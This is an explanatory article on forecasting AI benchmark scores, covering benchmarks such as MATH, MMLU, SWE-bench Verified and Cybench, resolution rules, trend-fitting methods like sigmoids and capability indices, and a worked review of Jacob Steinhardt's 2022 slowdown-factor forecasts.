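# Forecasting AI benchmark scores: trend extrapolation, slowdown factors and how forecasts are scored

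## What exactly does a forecast of a benchmark score say?

A forecast of a benchmark score is a prediction of how well the best AI system will do on a particular test by a particular date. AI researchers make these forecasts, as do superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on earlier questions) and crowds on platforms such as Metaculus and Hypermind. Some are made for paying clients. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), for example, reviews a set that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019.

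Forecasts of benchmark scores matter because people base decisions on the scores. For example, in the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic sets a threshold of 0.6 on an internal suite of AI-research tasks. A score below the threshold rules out a capability level specified in Anthropic's safety policy, and a score above it calls for closer scrutiny. The model scored 0.604. Forecasting such a result a year ahead would give a company or government that long to prepare.

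### Benchmarks and their scales

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score any AI system has reached by a given date. Like a sporting record, it can rise but cannot fall, and successive records may come from different companies using quite different methods.

Much of the early forecasting concerned two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. For MATH, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions and set aside 5,000 as the test. A program checks only the final answer, so a sound method that ends in a wrong answer gets no credit. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students also tried 20 problems, with an hour to work and all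 calculation done by hand. The student who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%, losing the rest to arithmetic errors.

MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, drawn largely from practice questions for real tests. Each question has four options, so the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, is 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, only about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. On MATH, where the system has to produce the answer itself, the chance level is close to zero.

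Five more benchmarks come from Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real Python projects. The system edits the code, and automatic tests decide whether the repair works.
- Cybench, which Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, introduced, has 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest and about 25 hours for the hardest.
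- OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Computer science students completed 72.4% of them.
- RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied at the start and 1 matches an expert's reference solution, so a system can score above 1.
- FrontierMath has 300 questions, which range, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, from upper-undergraduate level to problems that even Fields Medallists find challenging.

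A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score achievable in practice. It is often below 100% because some of the official answers or tests are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a hand check of a subset of MMLU questions that found a non-negligible proportion of errors. A system can lose marks for correctly answering questions whose official answers are wrong. For SWE-bench Verified, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the share of flawed problems is probably 5 to 10%, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. In its own runs of many models, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. The exact ceiling is unknown, so forecasters have to estimate it too. A few respondents to the 2025 survey predicted RE-Bench scores above the estimated maximum, which averages about 1.8 across the seven tasks.

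A benchmark's set of tasks is not always fixed. OSWorld, for example, is revised repeatedly. Epoch AI notes that an update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, and that a tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web. Scores from before and after the update do not measure quite the same thing, although both are reported as OSWorld scores.

### One number or a whole distribution

The simplest forecast is a point forecast, which is a single number, such as "71% by next December". Summaries of surveys usually take this form. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the headline figure for each question in the 2025 survey was the median of the individual forecasters' medians. A point forecast is easy to remember and to compare with the outcome. But it will nearly always be somewhat off, and the number alone doesn't show whether a ten-point miss is ordinary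 or very surprising.

A predictive distribution fills that gap by giving a probability to every possible score. Suppose the record on some benchmark stands at 50% today, and a forecaster describes her expectations for a year from now as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 41st | 50th | 75th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 53% | 63% | 68% | 71% | 79% | 89% | 94% |

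A percentile is the score that the result has a given chance of falling at or below. The forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the record will be 63% or lower, and a 75% chance that it will be 79% or lower. The 50th percentile, 71%, is the median, so she thinks the result is as likely to be above it as below. Her 90% forecast interval runs from the 5th percentile, 53%, to the 95th, 89%, leaving a 5% chance on each side. She gives no probability to scores under 50%, since a record cannot fall.

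Let F(x) be the probability the forecaster gives to a final score of x or less. Her median is the x at which F(x) = 0.5, and her 90% interval runs from the x at which F(x) = 0.05 to the x at which F(x) = 0.95. Once the actual score s is known, F(s) shows where it falls in her distribution.

If the record turns out to be 68%, the result falls at the 41st percentile of her forecast, because F(68) = 0.41. She had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, so the result should not surprise her. If the record turns out to be 94%, the result falls at her 99th percentile, and she had given only a 1% chance to a higher score. Either something rare has happened or her distribution was wrong, and she can't tell which from one result.

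How surprising a score is depends on the width of the forecaster's interval as well as the score's distance from the median. A second forecaster might share her median of 71% but be much less sure, with a 90% interval from 51% to 96%. A score of 94% would be high for him but still inside his interval. The two forecasters have the same point forecast but different probability distributions, so a good scoring rule will give them different scores.

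A forecast also needs the date it was made. On Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), the crowd's median was about 95%, with a quarter of the probability below 93% and another quarter above 97%. The result was 94.8%, very close to the median. The same distribution would have been impressive in December 2021, when the question opened, but forecasters could revise their numbers as new results came in until the question resolved on 1 January 2025.

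### What counts as the result

Every forecasting question ends with a resolution, the official decision on what the outcome was. The person who decides applies the question's text rather than judging how capable AI has become in general. The text specifies which systems count, under what conditions, and by when.

In practice, a forecast of a benchmark score is usually a forecast of a published score. In the 2021 Hypermind contest, for example, a MATH result from a model that nobody outside the laboratory could use could count, but only if it appeared in a paper or through the laboratory's official channels. Forecasters therefore have to predict what laboratories will publish as well as what their systems can do. Epoch AI read the reasons that respondents gave in the 2025 survey and found that many expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores because such scores might attract scrutiny.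 This is probably one reason their forecasts were too low.

The deadline can matter a lot. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), his review of the Hypermind contest, notes that a score of 50.3% on MATH came out on the day the question for June 2022 resolved. The previous record was about 7%, and forecasters had expected 12.7%. If the result had come out a day later, their forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

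Rules about tools can change a score nearly as much. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems*, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could write and run Python programs. GPT-4 scored 42.2% on MATH without code and 69.7% with it. The score rose to 84.3% when the team also had the model check its answers with code and take a weighted vote among several attempts. The paper appeared in August 2023, too late for that year's 30 June deadline. The result did not count for later years either, because the forecasting questions about MATH were meant to exclude calculators, as a clarification on Metaculus had stated in early 2022.

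There is a decent argument for excluding scores achieved with tools. The students whose scores served as the human comparison had worked by hand, and many competition problems become easy once a short script can try a thousand candidate answers, so that they test only the ability to set up the script. Others thought a system with tools was exactly what was worth forecasting. Either choice is defensible, but a forecaster needs to know which one applies, and here that was harder to find out than it should have been. At least one reader looked through the text of a companion question, found no restriction on tools, and asked why the 84.3% should not count.

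The number of attempts mattered for the 2025 question on SWE-bench Verified. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for its model o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not accept it. It was a "pass@5" score, meaning that the system made five attempts at each problem and the problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. The rules exclude such scores on the grounds that a working programmer does not normally have the hidden tests and so cannot use them to pick the best of five repairs. The prediction market Manifold copied these rules for its own question, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*.

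Under the single-attempt rule, the record at the end of 2024 was about 62%. But Epoch AI's later table of results lists 71.7% as the starting score for people who answered after the o3 announcement. A forecaster who took 71.7% as the current record and added a year's progress started nearly ten points too high.

For Cybench, the same survey took the opposite approach to attempts. Manifold's version, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, allowed up to ten per task, on the grounds that human teams in these competitions can generally submit more than one answer. The question asked for the best percentage on the original 40 tasks, and it resolved at 82%, the score of Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic had run only 39 tasks, citing "infrastructural and timing constraints", so the 82% was 32 out of 39. The score out of 40 would have been 80% if the missing task counted as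 a failure and 82.5% if it counted as a success.

That gap is too small to have made the median forecast of 62% accurate. The number of attempts may matter more. Anthropic's 82% was an average success rate for single attempts, but the question's rules allowed ten, so a run that used all ten might well have scored higher. If so, the official outcome was too low under those rules, and the forecasters missed by more than the recorded 20 points.

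The choice of tasks can also change the score of an unchanged model. Anthropic later moved to a subset of 35 Cybench tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scores 89%, according to a summary page also titled *Cybench*. That is seven points higher than its score on the earlier set of 39. The model solved about 31 of the 35 tasks, compared with 32 of the 39, so it probably failed most of the four tasks that were dropped. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 100% on the same subset, so a later model cannot score higher.

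## How is a trend fitted to past scores and carried forward?

To fit a trend, a forecaster starts with a list of record scores and their dates. She chooses a formula for a curve, finds the version that passes closest to the past scores, and reads off its value at the future date. The closest curve is usually the one with the smallest sum of squared gaps between it and the scores, a method called least squares. The forecast depends far more on what she puts on the horizontal axis (calendar time, computing power or a measure of general ability) and the shape of curve she allows than on this fitting step.

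### Lines and sigmoids in time

The simplest choice is a straight line, y = c + mt, where y is the score, t is the time in months and m is the number of points gained per month. It needs only two dated scores, and it assumes that every month adds the same number of points, whether the record is 10% or 90%. Suppose a record rises from 20% to 40% in a year, or about 1.7 points a month. The line then gives 60%, 80% and 100% for the next three years, and an impossible 120% for the year after.

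Since no percentage score can pass 100%, forecasters often prefer a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out flat, climbs most steeply at 50% and flattens again towards the top:

y = 1/(1 + exp(−(at + b)))

Here y is a fraction between 0 and 1, a sets how fast the score climbs, and b sets when the climb happens. The log-odds of a score, ln(y/(1 − y)), are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, and in this formula they equal at + b. A sigmoid therefore assumes that the log-odds rise by the same amount every month. Fitting one also requires only two dated scores, but neither can be zero, because zero has no log-odds.

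In the example, a score of 20% has log-odds of −1.39 and a score of 40% has log-odds of −0.41, so the log-odds rose by 0.98 in one year. If they rise by the same amount in each of the next three years, they reach 0.58, 1.56 and 2.54, which convert back to scores of 64%, 83% and 93%.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
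| Sigmoid, ceiling 100% | 20% | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Sigmoid, ceiling 90% | 20% | 40% | 62% | 78% | 85% |

With a ceiling of 100%, the sigmoid's yearly gains are 20, 24, 19 and 10 points. It runs ahead of the line while the score passes through the steep middle, then falls behind in the fourth year. The sigmoid therefore already slows near the ceiling, even though a stays constant. A forecaster who also applies a slowdown factor is assuming that a will fall.

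The last row of the table uses the formula multiplied by a ceiling L of 90%. The two sigmoids differ by only 2 points in the first forecast year but by about 8 in the third, so early scores give little evidence of where the ceiling is. Epoch AI now estimates that 43% of the main set of questions in the original version of FrontierMath contain errors, which implies a ceiling of about 57%. The record of 40.7% at the end of 2025 was therefore already about 70% of that ceiling, and a sigmoid fitted with a ceiling of 100% would have overestimated how much scores could still rise.

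A standard sigmoid is also symmetrical, so it leaves the floor and approaches the ceiling at the same pace, but real scores may not. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a straight line, a sigmoid and a Gompertz curve to the record scores of several benchmarks. A Gompertz curve is S-shaped too, but it approaches the ceiling more slowly than it leaves the floor. No single shape or ceiling fitted all the benchmarks.

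### Sigmoids in training compute

Time stands in for things that improve models and grow over time, such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Some forecasters therefore replace t in the sigmoid with the logarithm of training compute. This assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log-odds, whoever trains the model and whenever they do it. It also requires a compute figure for every model in the data. To predict when models will reach a given score, the forecaster must also predict how training compute will grow.

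David Owen ran the best-known early backtest of this method, described in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) and published as a paper in 2024. He used 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering a 100,000-fold range of compute. He placed every model on a common compute scale using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's size and quantity of training data to how well it predicts text. He then fitted sigmoids relating that scale to scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. For the backtest, he hid the scores of the models with the most compute, fitted the curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden scores. His predictions across a tenfold increase in compute missed the overall benchmark scores by 6 percentage points on average.

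Individual BIG-Bench tasks were harder to predict. Owen predicted more than half of them with an error below 10%, but he missed some by much more, partly because models can acquire an ability quite suddenly as they grow. He also found that the method works only once scores have begun to climb. Weak models all score close to the floor, and a curve fitted only to them gives little idea of when scores will start to rise steeply.

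In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on thousands of open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). They fitted a sigmoid to the score that 98% of models at each level of compute fall below, which is more useful for forecasting record scores than a curve fitted to the average. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, too many new models scored above the curve. Developers were evidently learning to get better math performance from the same compute, which a curve based only on compute cannot account for.

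The sigmoid's error in that share averaged 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, against 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The test was easier than forecasting usually is, because the later periods were only three months long and Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only at levels of compute that both periods covered. They did not test how well a curve predicts models larger than any it was fitted to.

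Compute figures are now often missing for the systems that set records. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 systems and found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including all those from 2026. A forecaster can still fit the curve to open-weight models, but must then assume that closed models follow it too.

### From date to index, and from index to score

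Release dates are public, so many forecasters use them to predict scores, but in two steps. They first fit a line that predicts a capability index, a single number for a model's general ability, from the release date. They then fit a sigmoid that predicts the score on the benchmark of interest from the index. Many models have an index value but no score on that benchmark, so the trend over time can use much more data. The second fit needs a reasonable number of models with both an index value and a score.

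The two-step method assumes that a single number can describe general ability well enough, that this number rises steadily, and that models with the same number will get similar scores on the benchmark. There is decent evidence for the first assumption. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. Even for pairs from different fields, such as coding and mathematics, the median was 0.68.

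Scores track release date less closely when the data include all models, because developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor behind models' scores. People forecasting record scores usually fit the line only to models that were the best when they came out.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Two predict the score directly, one from a model's release date and the other from its training compute. The other four use one of these inputs to predict a measure of general ability, then predict the score from that measure. One such measure is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between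 models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one.

They backtested all six methods on 38 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open-weight models' scores. They fitted each method to the oldest models, predicted the scores of the next ones, added those models to the data and repeated the process. This expanding window kept later models out of every prediction. The most accurate method predicted a principal component from the date and then the score from that component. Its average error was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 percentage points, compared with 0.095 for the method that went through Elo and 0.125 for the one that predicted the score directly from the date.

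Forecasting by way of general ability therefore cut the error by up to a third. With 38 models, the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is too small to show that the principal component is really better. For their forecasts of leading systems, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo, which is available for the closed models that the leaderboard leaves out.

The researchers made two kinds of forecast for January 2026, which differ in elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from a model. For the low-elicitation forecasts, they ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a simple scaffold, the program that lets a model run commands and see the results. The high-elicitation forecasts are for the best agents anyone has built. On SWE-bench Verified, the low-elicitation forecast was about 55% and the high-elicitation forecast was 87% (the paper's introduction gives 85%). The choice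 of scaffold therefore mattered far more than the choice between Elo and the principal component.

The results that settled the AI 2025 survey also make it possible to check these forecasts:

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Record at the end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

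The comparison for SWE-bench Verified is fair because both numbers refer to the best published agents. The low forecast of 55% is for models run with a simple scaffold, so the 80.9% score doesn't show that it was a huge underestimate. Checking it would require running a model from late 2025 with the same scaffold.

On Cybench, the one task missing from Anthropic's run is far too little to explain a 16-point miss.

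The RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was too low, though the size of the miss is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the 1.13 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro covers only five of the seven tasks. If the model had made no progress on the other two and scored 0 on both, its average over all seven would still have been 0.81.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because their method did not account for recent gains from letting models do more computation while answering. That may explain why the forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low, but not why the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

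### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a capability index that covers closed and open models alike. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b is high when a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score.

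A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. Chess ratings similarly compare players who have never met. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The estimates don't use release dates, yet when Ho and colleagues plotted the abilities of the best models against their release dates, the points lay close to a straight line, which gives some support for extending it.

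The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models without this ability, the rate is 6 points a year.

A forecaster turns an index forecast into a benchmark forecast by extending the trend line to the chosen date and putting the resulting ability into the benchmark's sigmoid. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, and today's best model, also at 150, scores 50%. If the index rises by 14 points over the next year, the expected score is σ(0.15 × 14), or 89%. If it rises by 6, the expected score is 71%. A forecaster who knows the benchmark's difficulty and slope exactly can still be off by 18 percentage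 points because she extended the wrong line.

A forecaster can predict the trend in models' general ability correctly and still be wrong about a particular benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its general ability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. They suggest that when developers specialise like this, it may be better to extrapolate the benchmark's own scores directly.

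Past values of the index can also change, because the whole index is re-estimated whenever a score is added. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking has a value of 140.6 in the data behind Epoch AI's guide to interpreting the index. In a later table the model has 144.4, partly because the index now takes each model's best result across settings. The difference equals about three months of progress at the recent rate, so someone checking an old forecast needs to know which edition of the index it referred to.

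### Which curve has forecast best?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a backtest of eight curves on four measures of AI ability. The measures were the ECI, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, an index built from the machine-learning test WeirdML V2, and the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The researchers again used an expanding window and judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

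On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines on the other three, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't show how fast it will be in the future.

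The winning method also relies partly on hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models in the summer of 2024, because there were none. The researchers knew where to divide the data because the change had already happened. Their result is a good reason to use the recent, steeper line now, but a forecaster at the time would not have done as well.

### What a fitted interval leaves out

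Researchers, including Pimpale and colleagues, often use bootstrapping to put a range around a fitted forecast. They draw a new data set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, then fit the curve again and record its value at the future date. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, they take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the recorded values as a 90% range. If leaving out a model or two changes the forecast a lot, the range will be wide.

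This range describes uncertainty about where the curve lies and may not include the scatter of individual models around it. Epoch AI says the bands on its charts are intervals for the expected score at a given index value, not for the score a particular model will get. In the data behind those charts, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking both had an index value of 138.6. On a set of practice problems for the AIME, an American mathematics competition, o3-mini scored 64% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40%.

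The bootstrap also leaves out uncertainty about the choice of curve, since every round fits the same formula. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows how that choice can go wrong. It fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons, which METR had described as growing exponentially. A later version, *Position*, reported that the curve had already passed its inflection point, after which growth starts to slow. The paper compared the curves on the same data used to fit them, which is weak evidence of how well they predict new data. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released did not follow the predicted flattening.

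The paper's stated aim was only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to produce a rigorous forecast. The criticism is fair, because two curves can fit past scores about equally well and still give different forecasts within a year. Bootstrapping either curve would give a fairly narrow range that doesn't account for the possibility that the other curve is right. A forecaster can partly address this by fitting several curves and mixing their distributions, but must then decide how much weight to give each one.

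A curve fitted to past scores cannot anticipate a new training method. Ho and colleagues checked how well their trend line for the best models would have predicted scores if they had extended it from September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived. The forecast would have been slightly too low over the following year. They deliberately chose the worst possible moment, so a slight miss is a respectable result for such a simple method. But all the models that later advanced the frontier were reasoning models, and nothing in the earlier data indicated that they were coming.

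Using record scores introduces its own bias. If five equally good models each have a 60% chance of solving any one of 40 tasks, their scores will typically vary by about 8 points either side of 60% through luck alone, and the best of the five will score about 69% on average. If developers release ten models the next year instead of five, the record will tend to rise again even if no model is any better. Developers also choose which results to publish. Resampling the published records can't correct for this, because every record went through the same selection.

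A bootstrap also does not cover changes in how scores are measured. OpenAI reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath for its model o3, while the best score in Epoch AI's own tests was 18.7%. The record at the end of 2025, 40.7%, was an Epoch AI result. The gain over the year was 16 points from OpenAI's figure, or 22 points from Epoch AI's.

Switching to a new version of a test can also make a trend appear steeper, with no change in the systems. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both the first and revised versions of its time horizon. A twofold difference between two systems on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold difference on the new one.

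A trend is hardest to fit when a benchmark has almost no history. Suppose the best system solves 3 of 300 problems one year and 6 the next. A sigmoid through these two scores reaches 50% five and a half years after the second score. If the first system had solved 2 problems instead of 3, the curve would reach 50% two years sooner. An index doesn't help much here, because the benchmark's difficulty and slope are just as hard to estimate from scores near zero. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method makes new benchmarks look harder than they are for this reason, which would make forecasts for them too low.

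ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar environments by interacting with them, is a recent example. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), when people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). That is a rise of at least 5.9 in log-odds in about eight months, roughly nine times the rate of a score that goes from 20% to 40% in a year.

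A forecaster in March had no slope to estimate, and a straight line through the available scores would have stayed near zero. She could have looked at other benchmarks instead. According to Ho and colleagues, most of them saturate within years or even months of release. A forecast based on those benchmarks would have had to cover a very wide range of scores, but it could have given some probability to a score like 79%.

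## How does a slowdown factor turn a trend into a forecast?

Forecasters often expect progress to continue, but more slowly than before. The simplest way to put that expectation into numbers is to multiply the past rate of progress by a slowdown factor, f:

forecast = current score + f × past monthly rate × months ahead

With a slowdown factor of f = 1, the forecast continues the straight line, and with f = 0 it stays at the current record. Suppose a record stands at 40% and has been rising by 2 points a month. The straight line gives 64% a year from now, and a factor of 0.5 gives 52%. A forecaster who expects progress to speed up can choose a factor above 1.

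The best-documented use of this method is a pair of forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, published in July 2022. Forecasters in the Hypermind contest he had commissioned had just badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and he thought he had too. He and his research group spent about an hour forecasting the record scores on both benchmarks for 30 June 2023, and he published the reasoning with the numbers.

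### The forecast for MATH

The MATH record was 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% on 30 June 2022, when Google announced the result of Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical and technical text. Steinhardt put the rate of progress at about 2.9 points a month. Over the next 12 months, that gives:

- with no slowdown, 50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%
- at 60% of the past pace, 50.3 + 0.6 × 12 × 2.9 = 71.2%, which he rounded to 71%

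The rate was unreliable. Nearly all of the gain came from Minerva, so a forecaster who calculated the rate a day before its release would have found almost no progress. The rate of 2.9 points a month was also calculated over 15 months, but the two dates are nearly 16 months apart. A more exact rate is 2.7 points a month, which gives a forecast of 83% without a slowdown and 70% with the slowdown factor.

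Steinhardt chose 60% after looking at the history of other machine-learning data sets, where large early gains had usually given way to smaller ones, and the slowdown was sometimes huge. He expected a milder slowdown on MATH because he could see many easy improvements that nobody had made yet. He estimated the number by judgment rather than calculating it from this evidence, writing, "Maybe progress is 60% as fast as before?"

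With the slowdown factor, Steinhardt was predicting that progress would slow for reasons other than the 100% ceiling. Allowing for the ceiling would not have lowered the forecast, since a sigmoid through the same two scores gives about 88% for June 2023, higher than the straight line's 85%.

Steinhardt also approached the question by listing the improvements somebody might make to Minerva and guessing how many points each would add. The largest was a better way of choosing an answer. Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer, a method called majority voting, which had raised its score by almost 17 points. But on at least 68% of the problems, a smaller version of Minerva had produced a correct, properly reasoned solution in at least one of its 256 attempts. That was about 25 points more than it scored by majority voting, so Steinhardt could easily imagine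 a better way of choosing adding 8 points.

The list also included more training on mathematical text, a larger model, and better use of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Assuming a large organisation made a serious attempt, he gave a 25% chance that the total gain would be below 14 points (a score of 64%), a 50% chance that it would be below 21 points (71%), and an 80% chance that it would be below 28 points (78%).

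The list and the slowdown factor both gave 71%. He had the list in mind when he chose the factor, so this agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the two estimates were independent. If he had seen fewer easy improvements, he would presumably have chosen a lower factor too, and the two methods would still have roughly agreed.

He then estimated the chance of a year without a major advance. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set records across many tasks, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at a steady average rate, their number in any year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^(−λ), where λ is the average number per year. With λ = 1.7, that chance is 18%. For papers that specifically improved mathematical reasoning, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none.

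If the two kinds of work were independent, the chance of getting neither would be 0.18 × 0.33, or 6%. Steinhardt thought that if one kind made little progress in a year, the other probably would too. He also noted that the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH, or might not use all of Minerva's methods. He settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress.

He combined all this by intuition into a distribution with a median of 71%. Its 12th percentile was 55%, which matches the 12% chance he gave that the record would rise by at most 5 points. The Metaculus crowd's median was 74%, so he raised his own median to 73% and raised most of the other percentiles too. The last row of the table shows the slowdown factors that would produce his final scores.

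| Percentile | 10th | 33rd | 50th | 80th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score in June 2023 | 55% | 66% | 73% | 84% | 90% |
| Equivalent factor | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.14 |

A distribution over scores is therefore also a distribution over f, and his was very wide. He gave nearly a 20% chance that progress would be at least as fast as before, and a 10% chance that it would be less than a seventh as fast. The 60% in his reasoning was only a rough centre for this range.

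### The forecast for MMLU

The official MMLU record was 67.5%, which DeepMind's Chinchilla had set in March 2022. The past rate of improvement depended heavily on the period measured. The record had risen by 7.5 points in the roughly three months before Chinchilla, but by only 16.1 points in the 17 months before that. Steinhardt settled on 1.2 points a month, close to the average since GPT-3.

He chose a factor of 0.75 this time. He thought researchers had already made so many attempts at MMLU that the burst of early gains was over, so he expected less further slowdown. At 75% of the past pace, the record would rise by 0.75 × 12 × 1.2 = 10.8 points in a year.

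Steinhardt added these points to 74.2% rather than to Chinchilla's 67.5%. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57 in MMLU, while Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A single model with Minerva's score on those subjects and Chinchilla's on the rest would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points overall, for a total of 74.2%. No such model existed, and building one would take new training, because the two models came from separate laboratories. He gave about a 65% chance that somebody would combine their strengths within the year, but he still treated that total as the effective current score. This gave him forecasts of 85% with the slowdown factor and 89% without it.

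His list of likely improvements gave a lower figure, about 79%. He was inclined towards a median of 83%, then subtracted a point for the 18% chance that no new record-setting language model would appear. In that case, he thought, the record would probably stay between 67.5% and 74.2%. His final distribution had its 18th percentile at 74%, its 25th at 77%, its median at 82% and its 75th at 89%. The Metaculus crowd's forecast was similar, so he didn't change his own.

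He assumed a slowdown, but his median forecast of 82% was no lower than the old trend would predict without one. The median is 14.5 points above the official score of 67.5%, and the old trend gives a rise of 14.4 points. The 6.7 points he added to the starting score cancelled out the slowdown factor and his other downward adjustments.

### Which factors would have been right?

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH record on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU record was 86.4%, at the 66th. His forecast was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU, but neither result was surprising.

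The slowdown formula can be turned round to find the factor that would have given exactly the right answer:

f = (result − starting score) / (past monthly rate × months ahead)

For MATH this is (69.6 − 50.3) / (2.9 × 12), or 0.55. For MMLU the answer depends on the starting score.

| | MATH | MMLU from 74.2% | MMLU from 67.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend with no slowdown | 85.1% | 88.6% | 81.9% |
| Trend with Steinhardt's factor | 71.2% | 85.0% | 78.3% |
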